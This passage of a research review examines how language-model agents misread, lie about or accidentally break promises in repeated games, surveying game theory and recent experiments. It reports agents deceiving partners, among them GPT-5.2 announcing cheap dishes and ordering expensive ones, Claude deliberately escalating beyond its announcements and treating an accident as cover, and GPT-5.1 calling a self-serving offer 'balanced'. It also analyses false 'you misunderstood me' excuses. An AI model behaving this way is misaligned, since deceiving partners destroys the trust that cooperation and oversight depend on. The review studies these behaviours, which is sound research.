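where q_i is the state's prior probability, V_i is the receiver's payoff for identifying it correctly, and x^i is the signal that the sender uses for it. Expectations and stakes thus affect how the receiver interprets a signal, although they do not affect the channel itself.

The model still assumes that errors are independent each time the sender uses the channel. Hernández and von Stengel show how much this assumption matters by asking whether a code is stable, meaning that neither side would gain by abandoning it while the other kept it. If the channel carries only two symbols and its errors are independent, every code is stable as long as the receiver decodes optimally and breaks ties consistently. If errors in successive symbols depend on one another, the theorist has to treat each whole sequence as a single symbol. Stability is then guaranteed in general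 only for codes that the receiver could not improve by replacing one codeword. The model also assumes that both sides know all the error probabilities, which is seldom true of agents from different developers.

### Noisy talk

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) adds errors to Crawford and Sobel's model of a sender and receiver with different interests. With probability ε, the receiver gets a message drawn at random from a fixed distribution instead of the one the sender chose, and can't tell whether this has happened. In this model, a small amount of such noise can make both sides better off.

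In an example calculated from their formulas, an adviser knows a number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to guess it exactly, but the adviser wants the guess to be 0.3 too high. Without noise, the adviser is so tempted to exaggerate that the receiver learns nothing and always guesses 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.083. The best level of noise is about 13.5 per cent. At that level, one special message means that the number is above 0.13, and the adviser sends other messages at random when it is lower.

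On receiving the special message, the receiver guesses 0.57. Any other message could have come from an adviser with a low number, or it could be a special message that was received incorrectly, so the receiver guesses 0.30. If errors were impossible, it would guess only 0.07, and an adviser with a low number would rather send the special message. The guess of 0.30 is high enough that such an adviser no longer prefers the special message. The receiver therefore learns something, and its average squared error falls to 0.070.

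This works because an error practically never produces the special message, which is one of infinitely many. But an agent that misreads an offer is likely to mistake it for something close in meaning, such as a threat or a condition, rather than for a random message. The benefits of noise in this model are therefore no reason to expect benefits from misread sentences.

Noise can also do harm when both sides want the same thing. Suppose the adviser honestly reports the number, and the receiver knows that 10 per cent of messages are errors. When the receiver reads "0.9", it guesses only 0.86, because the message might be meaningless. The adviser then has a reason to exaggerate. Blume and colleagues show that the two sides can avoid this by using only a few of the many available messages. Nearly all errors then fall outside the agreed set, so the receiver can recognise them.

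In an extension, Blume and colleagues let the probability of an error vary with the message. Their main result still holds as long as some messages are reliable enough, even if nearly all the others are very unreliable. But they leave for future research the case in which the original message also affects what the receiver gets when an error occurs. This case matters most for misreading, because an agent that turns offers into threats harms cooperation more than one that turns them into nonsense, which would at least alert the receiver to the error.

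Bauch (2023), in *Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise*, drops the assumption that players know how noisy the channel is. The sender and receiver share a common interest, know only a range of possible error rates and distributions, and guard against the worst case. The sender can ignore this uncertainty. When the payoff depends on squared errors, as in the example above, the receiver gives the message less weight on arrival than it had planned. In a repeated game, a similar reaction could make an agent discount a sincere promise because it doesn't know how far to trust its own reading. However, Bauch studies a single exchange, and language models may not guard against the worst case.

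### Language barriers

In the models described so far, errors happen while a message travels from sender to receiver. *Language Barriers* (Blume and Board, 2009) shows how misunderstandings can arise even when every message arrives intact. In its model, agents differ in which messages they can use or tell apart, and each knows only its own abilities.

One of their examples fits a supplier that reports how late a delivery will be, where any delay from zero to one week is equally likely. Both sides want the buyer to plan for the right delay. Every supplier can write "in progress", but only half can also write "badly delayed". A supplier with both phrases uses the second for delays of more than about 0.62 weeks. A buyer that reads "in progress" doesn't know which kind of supplier it has, so it plans for a delay of 0.43 weeks. It would plan for 0.31 weeks if it knew the supplier had both phrases,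 and 0.50 if it knew the supplier had only one.

The buyer's plan is wrong on average for either kind of supplier, even though the message was transmitted correctly. The error is also specific to a particular pair of agents and would probably recur in their next exchange, as with the agents that always misread. In this respect, the model describes misreading better than any version of random noise does.

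The published version, *Language Barriers* (2013), adds that communication can suffer badly even when both sides know they have enough language for the task. But *Communication under language barriers* (2019) identifies conditions in which such barriers do no harm and may even help. As with noise, whether the barriers help or harm depends on the interests of the two sides and on how they use their messages.

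Blume and Board leave out surprise. The buyer knows how common each kind of supplier is and how each kind uses its phrases, so its plan already accounts for the ambiguity. When a delivery comes later than planned, the buyer has no reason to think it was deceived. Retaliation begins when an agent is confident in a wrong reading. A model of retaliation would need agents with mistaken beliefs about each other's language, and further rounds in which they could act on those beliefs.

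Simulations of repeated games could start to model errors more realistically without a new theory. The program could replace its single error rate with rates that depend on the kind of message, the receiver and what the receiver saw in the previous round. It would also need to record which phrases each receiver has misread, so that the same errors recur.

### When a coin flip will do

Such a program needs many more measurements. With ten kinds of message, five receivers, two possible previous readings and two directions of error, it has 200 error rates. Measuring a rate of 4 per cent to within one percentage point takes about 1,500 independent tests, so measuring all 200 would take about 300,000. A researcher without these data would have to guess most of the rates, and the extra detail would make the results look more accurate than they are.

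The coin-flip model has a single number, which a researcher can vary while holding everything else constant. It also makes studies comparable. If each study used a different pattern of misreading, nobody could tell whether two results differed because of the agents or because of the errors. Willis and colleagues defend the repeated prisoner's dilemma on similar grounds, because it let them compare language models' strategies with programs written decades earlier.

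The most important practical lesson from the model also survives in the examples above. These are the long-run payoffs of plain and generous tit-for-tat with each kind of error:

| Errors | Plain tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of reports, in both directions | 2.25 | 2.93 |
| 4% of reports, only cooperation misread | 1.00 | 2.92 |
| 4% of agents misread all cooperation, average of all pairs | 2.84 | 2.93 |
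| The same, pairs with one misreader | 1.00 each | Misreader 2.70, partner 1.59 |

Some forgiveness is better than none in every row of the table. Concentrating the errors in a few agents can also help the population as a whole. With plain tit-for-tat, isolated one-sided errors eventually destroy cooperation everywhere, whereas errors confined to a few agents don't affect pairs without those agents. The coin-flip model therefore overestimates cooperation in some pairs and can underestimate it in the rest.

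A coin flip is a good approximation for accidents with a technical cause unrelated to the conversation, such as a payment tool that fails at random, and for occasional lapses caused by randomness in a model's output. For misread messages, it is acceptable if the agents vary their wording, change partners often and have similar error rates, because then no pair is likely to repeat the same mistake. In games of about ten rounds, even the coin flip's assumption of symmetry makes little difference to the average payoff, as the first example showed.

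Coin-flip noise is a poor model of misreading in long relationships between the same two agents, especially if they use fixed phrases or rely on stored summaries. A researcher who uses it there can at least check how much the results depend on it by rerunning the simulation with the same overall error rate concentrated in a few pairs and reporting the worst pairs' payoffs alongside the average.

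## Telling a misreading from an accident or a lie

Suppose agents A and B share a server. On Monday A writes "I'll stay off the server until Friday", meaning it will start using the server on Friday morning. B thinks the promise covers Friday too and schedules a long job for that day. At the end of the week, B's job has failed, and a usage report shows that A ran a heavy job.

B may have misread the message, or A may have started its job by accident, changed its mind when urgent work came in, or lied. The right response depends on which happened. If B misread the message, B should correct its own record, and A has nothing to make up for. If A made an accidental move, B should be patient, and if A changed its mind, B needs to know its new plans. Only a lie gives B a reason to punish A or stop relying on its promises. But in every case B sees the same two things, a message and a move that contradicts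 B's reading of it.

### Weighing the explanations

B can weigh these explanations with Bayes' rule, as a receiver weighs possible meanings in Abbaschian's account. It multiplies each explanation's prior probability by the chance that A would use the server if that explanation were true, then divides the result by the sum of all four products. The numbers in the table are invented. If B misread the message, the chance that A used the server is 50 per cent, because A has a job to run on Friday only half the time. In the 92 per cent of cases that the table leaves out, none of the four things happened and A stayed off the server.

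| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance that A uses the server | Probability afterwards | Afterwards, if B thinks errors are rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B misread the message | 4% | 50% | 33% | 3% |
| A had an accident | 1% | 100% | 17% | 3% |
| A changed its mind | 1% | 100% | 17% | 31% |
| A lied | 2% | 100% | 33% | 63% |

If punishing an honest partner is as bad for B as letting a liar off, B should punish A only if a lie is more likely than not. The probability of a lie is 33 per cent, so B should not punish A. In the last column, B estimates that it misreads only 0.2 per cent of messages and that accidents happen only 0.1 per cent of the time. With nothing else changed, the probability of a lie nearly doubles, and punishment looks justified.

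B can improve its guess by looking up which day A used the server. If B misread the message, A must have used it on Friday. If the cause was an accident, a change of mind or a lie, A could have used it on any of the five days, with a one-in-five chance of Friday. Once B sees that it was Friday, the probability of a misreading rises to 71 per cent and the probability of a lie falls to 14 per cent. But if B thinks errors are rare, the probability of a lie falls only to 56 per cent, and B still punishes A.

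Experience may not correct such a belief. If B records every contradiction as a lie, its history will show many lies and no misreadings. B also can't rely on low confidence to reveal a misreading, since the reader that Li and colleagues tested was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The receivers in Yang and colleagues' experiment misread 2 to 5 per cent of plain factual questions, so an estimate of 0.2 per cent would have been far too low for any of them.

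### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how models judge each other when accidents can happen. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an action and then chose their actual action from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Once a side went as far as nuclear signalling, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that side's choice with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the affected side learned that this was an accident.

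These were implementation errors between rivals, not misreadings, so the experiment is useful here only as evidence of how models judge intent.

Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the affected models to consider disclosing them, but no model told its opponent that an escalation was unintended. The experiment therefore cannot show whether an opponent would have believed the explanation. Payne reports that opponents interpreted accidents as deliberate aggression, but gives examples rather than a count. After an accident on Claude's side, for instance, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had a "consistent escalation bias".

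Payne sees this as the human tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character. But the opponents' guess may have been reasonable. Payne's figures imply that roughly 105 of about 650 actions were clearly more severe than the side had announced. Even if all 46 accidents were among them, more than half of these escalations were deliberate. The program also encouraged suspicion by listing sharp departures from an announcement under a heading that called them "significant past deceptions", with no stated exception for accidents.

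GPT-5.2 also made the opposite mistake of assuming an honest error too readily, which can do as much harm. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne interprets Claude's private reasoning as showing that it was escalating on purpose, and GPT-5.2 lost the game.

A published criticism of the experiment is that accidents could only make an action more severe, which pushed the results towards war. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars occurred because an accident escalated a less severe action that GPT-5.2 had chosen, and both games ended before either side could explain or respond. No opponent ever saw an accidental concession, so it is also unclear whether the models would have inferred goodwill as readily as aggression.

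The models' silence is striking because the affected side knew what had happened, and contrition requires that knowledge. Rivals may have good reasons to keep quiet, and partners who want to cooperate might behave differently. But a sender whose message has been misread is in a worse position than either, because it doesn't know there is anything to explain.

### Plans, announcements and actions

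An experimenter can tell a lie from a change of mind by recording what the sender planned. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each, using GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In each round, an agent first privately wrote down the action it planned to take and the announcement it would make. It then made its announcement, saw everyone else's, and chose an action. If the planned action differed from the announcement and the agent followed its plan, the deviation was planned. If the planned action matched the announcement but the agent did something else, it had changed course at the last moment.

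In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, they had already planned more than 90 per cent of the deviations. But in the volunteer's dilemma, where everybody loses unless one player makes a sacrifice, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5 per cent of its deviations. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in one game and 62 per cent in another, so even a receiver that knows which model it is facing needs a different prior for each game.

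An agent that breaks its announcement may still be cooperating. In the diner's dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill equally. Each is tempted to order an expensive dish, but all do better if everyone orders a cheap one. GPT-5.2 agents playing among themselves and Llama agents both broke their announcements more than 96 per cent of the time. The GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap dishes and ordered expensive ones, whereas the Llama agents cooperated by ordering cheap dishes after announcing expensive ones.

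Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reaches its decision. In their prompt, they also asked the agent separately what it would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

Comparing a sender's plan, announcement and action can reveal that it planned to deviate from what it announced, but not how a receiver understood the announcement. Shi and colleagues infer the receiver's understanding from groups that mixed models. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 points a round, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, the Llama agent averaged 0.02 points, while the others averaged 2.62. The researchers conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as non-binding.

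Another possible explanation is that Llama orders cheap dishes whatever it reads. Llama agents also ordered cheap dishes in their own groups, where the others had announced expensive ones. An experimenter could test this by asking each agent, before it acts, what it expects every other agent to do. The answers would mostly show whether the agent believed the announcements, because each announcement named one of the available actions and left little room for misreading.

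### The same broken word, for different reasons

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, used a scripted liar to remove the doubt about the sender. Four players chose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. If all four hunted the stag, each got 10 points. A hare hunter always got 3, and a stag hunter got nothing if anyone else hunted a hare. Before each of the five rounds, every player broadcast one word. The scripted player always broadcast "stag" and then hunted a hare.

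In 20 such games, the other players hunted the stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round, but only 43 per cent in the second and 38 per cent in the fifth. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 permanently stopped hunting the stag in every game against the liar, whereas Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 seldom did. The liar's script never changed, so persisting could not help. The two models that gave up averaged 2.42 points a round, and the two that persisted averaged 0.45. After four rounds of deception, Qwen2.5 wrote that the players' cooperative words "might indicate a growing trust among the players".

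Repetition is normally strong evidence against an accident. If each round has an independent 5 per cent chance of an accident, four in a row will happen about six times in a million. Repetition is much weaker evidence against a misreading, because a receiver may misread the same phrase every time. In the stag hunt, though, the liar's message was a single word, so there was little to misread.

Players other than the scripted liar sometimes looked like liars too. GPT-4o sometimes hunted a hare in the first round, before anyone had deceived it. In one of these games, all four players had broadcast some form of "stag", but GPT-4o wrote that the differences in capitalisation could be a sign of uncertainty and that hunting a hare was safer. This comes close to misreading a trivial difference as doubt, although GPT-4o also gave the general risk as a reason. Its partners saw it say "stag" and then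 hunt a hare, as the scripted liar did.

Some broken promises were slips. In El Mir and colleagues' data, a model reasoned its way to one action and then entered the other in 29 of 12,600 decisions, or about one in 430. DeepSeek, for example, concluded that hunting the stag was safest and then chose the hare. Partners do not see the reasoning, so such a slip can look like a lie to them. An agent could still misread messages often, even though this kind of accident is rare.

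An agent's explanation can also contradict the decision it accompanies. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents traded resources, each trying to maximise its own gain. GPT-5.1 described one of its counteroffers as "more balanced", although the offer raised its own share of the gains from 26.7 to 93.3 per cent. It may have been bluffing or may have miscalculated, but an agent that can check such a claim can challenge it without knowing why it is false. Its partner objected, and the two reached a more balanced deal.

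Knowing who an error harms can help identify its cause. Erdogan and colleagues had agents bargain over the price of a single item without information about the other side. In 8.9 per cent of negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept an offer that was worse for it than no deal. A liar would have little reason to do that. This clue is missing in the prisoner's dilemma, where a defection always benefits the defector in the same round, whatever caused it.

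### Misunderstanding as an excuse

An agent accused of breaking a promise can answer "You misunderstood me". If its partner always accepts this excuse, the agent can defect in every round and get 5 points each time instead of 3. If its partner never accepts it, honest misreadings lead to retaliation. None of the experiments described here measures how often language-model agents offer or accept this excuse, but the payoffs limit how often a partner can safely accept it.

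Suppose A defects once, claims a misunderstanding and goes back to cooperating. With the usual payoffs, A gains 2 points by defecting and loses 3 in the next round if B rejects the excuse and punishes it. A therefore gains on average by lying if B accepts more than one excuse in three, the same limit as for generous tit-for-tat. If liars offer the excuse as often as honest partners do, B can't use it to tell them apart, and accepting it amounts to forgiving at random.

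B can do better if it can check the excuse, for instance by rereading the original message and accepting the excuse only if the wording allows the meaning A claims. Suppose 90 per cent of honest excuses and 20 per cent of false ones pass this test. A liar then gains 2 points but can expect to lose 2.4, so lying leaves it worse off on average. B also forgives nine in ten honest misunderstandings instead of one in three.

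A can defeat the test by wording its promises ambiguously from the start. If this raises the share of false excuses that pass to 60 per cent, a liar's expected loss falls to 1.2 points, and A does better by lying again. Agents may well see that ambiguity is useful. In several of Payne's games, Claude's private reasoning treated an earlier accident as useful cover for a deliberate escalation. That accident was real, but a false excuse would exploit the same uncertainty.

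B could also limit the number of excuses it accepts. Suppose A makes one promise a round and B misreads 4 per cent of them. In 50 rounds, B will misread two promises on average, and more than five in only 1.4 per cent of games. If B accepts up to five excuses, it will rarely punish an honest partner, and a liar can gain at most 10 points from false excuses. But the 1.4 per cent figure is correct only if misreadings are independent. If B misreads the same phrase every time A uses it, an honest partner could use up all five excuses in five rounds.

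## Whether talking helps cooperation more than misreading harms it

An agent that ignored all messages and watched only its partner's moves could never misread a promise or believe a false excuse, but it would lose two benefits of talking. A partner can use messages to say that it wants to cooperate before anyone has moved, and to explain a defection it did not intend. Researchers have compared games with and without messages, first with people and more recently with language models. These comparisons measure the net effect of talking, because the results include any harm from misreading.

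### What a promise is worth before the first move

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 180 people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2, and another 54 play it with each other. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. After each round there was an 80 per cent chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Suppose a player is choosing between grim trigger and constant defection, and expects the partner to do one or the other. These are the player's expected points over a whole game:

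| Player's strategy | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 150 | 68 |
| Always defect | 105 | 85 |

If p is the probability that the partner plays grim trigger, cooperating is the better choice when

$$150p + 68(1-p) > 105p + 85(1-p)$$

which means p greater than about 27 per cent. Two players who each put the probability at 20 per cent will both defect and get 85 points, when they could have had 150. A promise that raises the estimate to 40 per cent is enough to change both decisions, even though neither player fully believes it.

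People's behaviour in the experiment fits this account. They cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 per cent of rounds without chat, 84 per cent when they could chat once before each game, and 85 per cent when they could chat before every round. GPT-5.2's behaviour hardly changed. Without chat, it cooperated in the first round of at least 98 per cent of games, while only 50 to 65 per cent of people did. Many people therefore defected against a partner that was about to cooperate, and a short conversation removed much of this mistrust.

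The size of the effect is uncertain because Anwar and Georgalos ran the chat sessions with GPT-5.2 in Lancaster and the sessions without chat in Birmingham, so the comparison also includes any difference between students at the two universities. The same problem affects their finding that people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person under the same chat rules.

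Talking does not remove all doubt about whether a partner will cooperate. In *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andres, 2023), people who could talk still cooperated more when they had less to lose by cooperating with a defector. That loss would not matter to players who were certain their partners would cooperate. Some of the remaining doubt is reasonable, because a partner may lie. Andres did not test whether people had also misunderstood each other.

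### When players cannot be sure what their partner did

Anwar and Georgalos's players saw every move accurately, so they had no slips to explain in their messages. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) tested the value of explanations with 312 people. The computer had a one-in-eight chance of reversing each action a player chose. Games lasted eight rounds on average, so a pair could expect two reversals per game. In half of the sessions, players also had to tell their partner which action they had chosen, using one of two fixed sentences that always arrived intact.

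An example with invented numbers shows how such a message can help. Suppose a partner tries to cooperate in 80 per cent of rounds. If a player sees a defection, there is a 36 per cent chance that it was a slip. If the partner always reports its cooperation truthfully but lies about half of its deliberate defections, the message "I chose to cooperate" raises this chance to 53 per cent. If the partner lies about all of its deliberate defections, the message carries no information, so the chance stays at 36 per cent.

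The effect of messages depended on the payoffs. When cooperating gave the partner twice what it cost the player, messages raised first-round cooperation from 47 to 60 per cent. When it gave the partner only one and a half times the cost, messages lowered first-round cooperation from 39 to 28 per cent, and players lied more often. Arechar and colleagues suggest that messages may have made players more suspicious when cooperation was already hard to sustain.

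Misreading can't explain this decline, because the two sentences left almost nothing to misread. Players also saw a new partner's first message only after both had chosen their first action. The change in first-round cooperation therefore reflects what players expected from a game with messages, perhaps after experience with earlier partners.

Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, let people chat freely and varied what they could observe. In one version, players saw their partner's true action. In another, each player saw only a signal of that action, which was wrong 10 per cent of the time, and did not know which signal the partner had received. Such signals produce perception errors, the kind of error for which contrition fails.

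Chatting once before the game led to very high cooperation at the start, whether players could see true actions or only signals. This cooperation lasted when they saw true actions but declined much faster when they saw only signals, in which case they needed to chat before every round to keep it high. Dvorak and Fehrler report in their 2018 working paper that many players truthfully told their partner which signal they had received. A player who hears "I got a bad signal from you" learns that a coming defection is a response to that signal, which the player could not discover from its own moves. Players who could talk also overlooked more apparent defections and forgave more easily.

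Both experiments on noise show that talk can make up for errors in observing actions. But in both, the noise affected the actions or the signals about them, and every message arrived as written. If agents misread the messages themselves, talk is a less reliable remedy, because an explanation can be misread just like the report it is supposed to correct.

### Messages between language models

The largest reported gain in cooperation from messages between language models comes from a stag hunt, a game in which hunting the stag pays only if the others do it too. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested a group of four different models: Mixtral, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. They never cooperated without messages, but cooperated 48.3 per cent of the time when each could first send the others one word. Groups of two pairs of related models cooperated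 52.2 per cent of the time without messages and 50.0 per cent with them.

One word is enough in a stag hunt because it can name the action, and an agent that expects the others to hunt the stag has no reason to deceive them. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a public goods game, where incentives conflict more. Four players decided over ten rounds how much to put into a common pot, which the program multiplied and divided among them. They could also pay to punish one another.

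| Multiplier | Messages | Share contributed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

With a multiplier of 4, the result isn't surprising, because an agent gets back every token it contributes. With a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions but left the agents worse off on average. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute this to other agents exploiting and punishing those that had signalled cooperation. But exploitation cannot explain the lower average, because it only moves tokens between players, and each extra token in the pot should have raised the group's total by 0.6. The loss must come from punishment, which takes tokens from both the punisher and its target.

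Misreading may have contributed to this punishment, because a promise to "cooperate" does not specify how much an agent will contribute. In a game without messages, one of the models wrote that it would contribute half of its tokens to encourage the others. If an agent promised to cooperate and meant half, a partner that expected the full amount could have punished it for breaking its promise. This is a guess, because Madmoun and Lahlou did not ask the agents what they understood.

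They also compared messages with training in which agents first played shorter games and then received written lessons that Claude Opus 4.1 had drawn from those games. The lessons reduced payoffs in the public goods game by 27.4 per cent compared with no training. Many agents concluded from the short games that cooperation was futile and applied this to a longer game in which it could have worked. When agents received bland advice instead of the lessons, the same sequence of games led to higher payoffs than no training.

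Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that simple communication may be more reliable than training for coordination problems. But the gain from messages was in the stag hunt, a different game from the public goods game in which training caused a loss. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, messages reduced payoffs by 31 per cent, slightly more than training did. These percentages are rough, because agents with neither messages nor training averaged payoffs of 184.4 tokens in one experiment and 211.7 in another, in what appears to be the same game.

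In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary English messages with silence and with several kinds of number sequences, some of them random. They used four models and four games, and told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish. For each combination, they ran 50 single-round games and 20 ten-round games. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices for six of the 13 comparisons the researchers selected for testing, including those with the smallest and largest differences. For the ten-round games, it covers only the last round.

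| Model and pair | Game | English messages | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, both selfish | Prisoner's dilemma, once | 14 | 0 with silence |
| GPT-4o, one selfish | Stag hunt, once | 35 | 52 with silence |
| GPT-4o, one selfish | Prisoner's dilemma, ten rounds | 53 | 19 with numbers |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, both selfish | Prisoner's dilemma, once | 2 | 53 with decimal numbers chosen by the agents |
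| DeepSeek-V3, one selfish | Stag hunt, once | 37 | 88 in all other conditions |
| DeepSeek-V3, both selfish | Prisoner's dilemma, ten rounds | 18 | 96 with numbers |

Buscemi and colleagues used only GPT-4o in the January version of their study, which suggested that English messages helped most in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The October version shows that these messages had the opposite effect on DeepSeek-V3, so no single figure for the benefit of talking could describe both models.

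Where English messages reduced cooperation, the agents may have understood each other. Buscemi and colleagues told the agents to stay in character and be convincing. In one exchange, a selfish agent openly argued for defection, wrote that a heavier penalty "should shift to the other", and then defected. A partner that defects after reading this has understood the message, which revealed a hostile intention that silence would have hidden.

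Meaningless messages can also affect play. Buscemi and colleagues found that when both agents were cooperative, Mistral Large cooperated in 59 per cent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas if the program inserted random numbers as messages, and in 95 per cent in the comparison conditions. Part of any difference between messages and silence may therefore come from the extra text in the prompt.

The ten-round prisoner's dilemma was also unusual because the agents knew when it would end, and the prompt told them that only the penalty from the final round would count. They had little to gain from building up cooperation, so the results are weak evidence about longer relationships in which every round matters.

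### Stable play is not the same as cooperation

Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, studied smaller models (7 to 9 billion parameters) playing ten-round prisoner's dilemmas without knowing how long the game would last. In half of the games, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every move. The researchers described the game in six ways, for example as business or international relations, and ran 100 games for each model and description, with and without messages.

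They measured how steady cooperation was, not how high. For each round, they calculated the share of the 200 agents that cooperated, then fitted a smooth curve to the ten values and measured how far the values were from it. Messages made cooperation significantly steadier in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and description, and significantly less steady in none. For Qwen 2.5 in the business version, the average distance from the curve fell from 0.41 to 0.005.

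This measure can't show whether misreadings started quarrels. If two agents take turns retaliating, exactly one cooperates in each round, so the average stays at 50 per cent and play appears perfectly stable, as it also does under constant mutual defection. The measure also barely detects random behaviour, because it averages over so many agents. If all 200 tossed a coin for every move, the distance would typically be below 0.04.

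The large values without messages must therefore have come from many agents changing their moves at the same time. Lore and Heydari's results without randomness in the models' choice of words support this. Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3 then scored 0.5236 in 11 of their 12 versions of the game without messages, which is exactly the score of a population where everyone cooperates in one round and defects in the next. The agents were probably switching together between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and messages largely or completely stopped this. The scores do not show whether agents with messages settled on cooperation or defection.

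Lore and Heydari argue that predictable agents are easier to correct, even if they have settled on a poor outcome. That may be a good reason to let agents exchange messages, but it is a different benefit from cooperation.

Their most relevant result for misreading comes from networks of 50 agents, in which each agent sent one message to all its neighbours. Full sentences made play steadier or had no clear effect. Single words made it significantly less steady in three of twelve cases and steadier in two. The researchers suspect that a single word without context is too ambiguous and acts as noise. But the changes were small, and the researchers did not test how the receivers understood the words.

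### How much misreading the gain can absorb

Talking mainly helps at the start of a game, whereas every further message brings another chance of misreading. The length of the game therefore matters. Suppose 45 per cent of pairs would cooperate without messages and 80 per cent with them, roughly the shares of rounds with mutual cooperation in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment. Suppose also that agents exchange messages every round and that the first misreading ends their cooperation for good. If this happens with probability m after each round, and w is the probability of another round, a pair that starts out cooperating will do so in an average share of

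$$\frac{1-w}{1-w+wm}$$

of all rounds. Messages stop being worthwhile when 80 per cent of this share falls below 45 per cent. The table gives the highest rate of misreading that each agent can have before that happens.

| Average length of game | Highest tolerable rate per agent |
|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 10.2% of messages |
| 10 rounds | 4.4% |
| 50 rounds | 0.8% |

If agents misread 2 to 5 per cent of messages, the rate Yang and colleagues measured for factual questions, talking would clearly help in games of five rounds but do more harm than good in games of fifty. An experimenter who ran only short games would never see the harm. If the agents instead each sent one message before the game, they could misread a quarter of these messages and still do as well as without talking, however long the game lasted.

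People who chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round gained almost nothing over those who chatted once, so agents that can see each other's moves may do best to talk once and then rely on the record. Talking once is not enough when agents cannot see each other's moves. Dvorak and Fehrler's players needed regular conversation to keep cooperating in that case.

The assumption that one misreading ends cooperation forever is deliberately harsh. Some errors don't need to be forgiven, and agents that forgive can tolerate far more errors than this assumption allows.

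### Misreadings that do no harm

A receiver can misread a message and still act as the sender intended. For example, an agent might propose that both order less by writing "If you cut your order, I'll cut mine". Its partner may read this as a threat and cut its order to avoid trouble. Both agents then order less, as proposed, and neither has a reason to check what the other meant.

*Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) describes trained agents that interpret the same signals differently and still coordinate, until they meet new partners. The agents used learned signals, not natural language, so the result shows that such misunderstandings are possible but not how often language models have them.

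A new partner can expose a misreading that previously caused no errors. Suppose a packing agent sends the signal "1" for fragile parcels, and a loading agent has learned to read "1" as small. In their depot, the fragile parcels are exactly the small ones, so the misreading never causes a mistake. The loading agent then starts working with a packing agent from another depot, which also uses "1" for fragile parcels but sometimes ships large vases. The loading agent puts the first vase on the shelf for small parcels, and it breaks.

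In a repeated game, a misreading that does no harm at first may also cause trouble later with the same partner. The receiver that cut its order because it misread a message as a threat now believes the sender is a bully. If the sender later orders a little more than usual, the receiver may think the sender is carrying out the threat. Good results over many rounds are therefore weak evidence that two agents understand each other.

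Misreading a message can help cooperation. An agent that mistakes a threat for an offer may cooperate when it would otherwise have prepared for a fight. Researchers who compare games with and without messages would count this cooperation as a benefit of talking, even though the agents would have done worse if they had understood each other.

### Measuring the cost of misreading separately

Suppose agents cooperate in 60 per cent of games without messages and in 80 per cent with them. Talking then has a net benefit of 20 percentage points, but this figure does not show how much harm misreading did. If the agents had understood every message perfectly, they might have cooperated in 82 per cent of games, in which case misreading lowered cooperation by 2 points, or in 95 per cent, in which case it lowered cooperation by 15. A developer would have a strong reason to work on clearer messages only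 in the second case.

An experimenter could tell these cases apart by adding a condition in which the receiver learns what the sender meant. Before sending a message, the sender would choose its intended meaning from a fixed list, such as "I will cooperate next round" or "I will cooperate only if you do". The sender would do this in every game with messages, so that making the choice could not explain a difference between conditions. The program would show the chosen meaning to the receiver alongside the message only in the added condition.

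| Condition | What the receiver sees besides the rules and past moves |
|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing |
| Meaningless text | Random text as long as a message |
| Ordinary messages | The sender's words |
| Labelled messages | The sender's words and their intended meaning |

The difference between the last two conditions estimates how much misreading harms cooperation. Senders can still lie in both, because the label gives only the meaning the sender wants to convey. The condition with meaningless text measures how much of the effect comes from having more text in the prompt, as with Mistral Large.

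A label might also increase cooperation by repeating a promise the receiver had already understood. The experimenter could check this by showing each ordinary message to a separate copy of the receiver and asking what it means. If labels mainly changed play after messages the copy misread, they would be working by preventing misreadings. If they changed play just as much after messages the copy understood, repetition would be the better explanation.

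None of the experiments compared here has all of these conditions. Arechar and colleagues gave players two fixed sentences, which resemble labels, but did not test free-form messages. Dvorak and Fehrler let players write whatever they liked and did not test labels.

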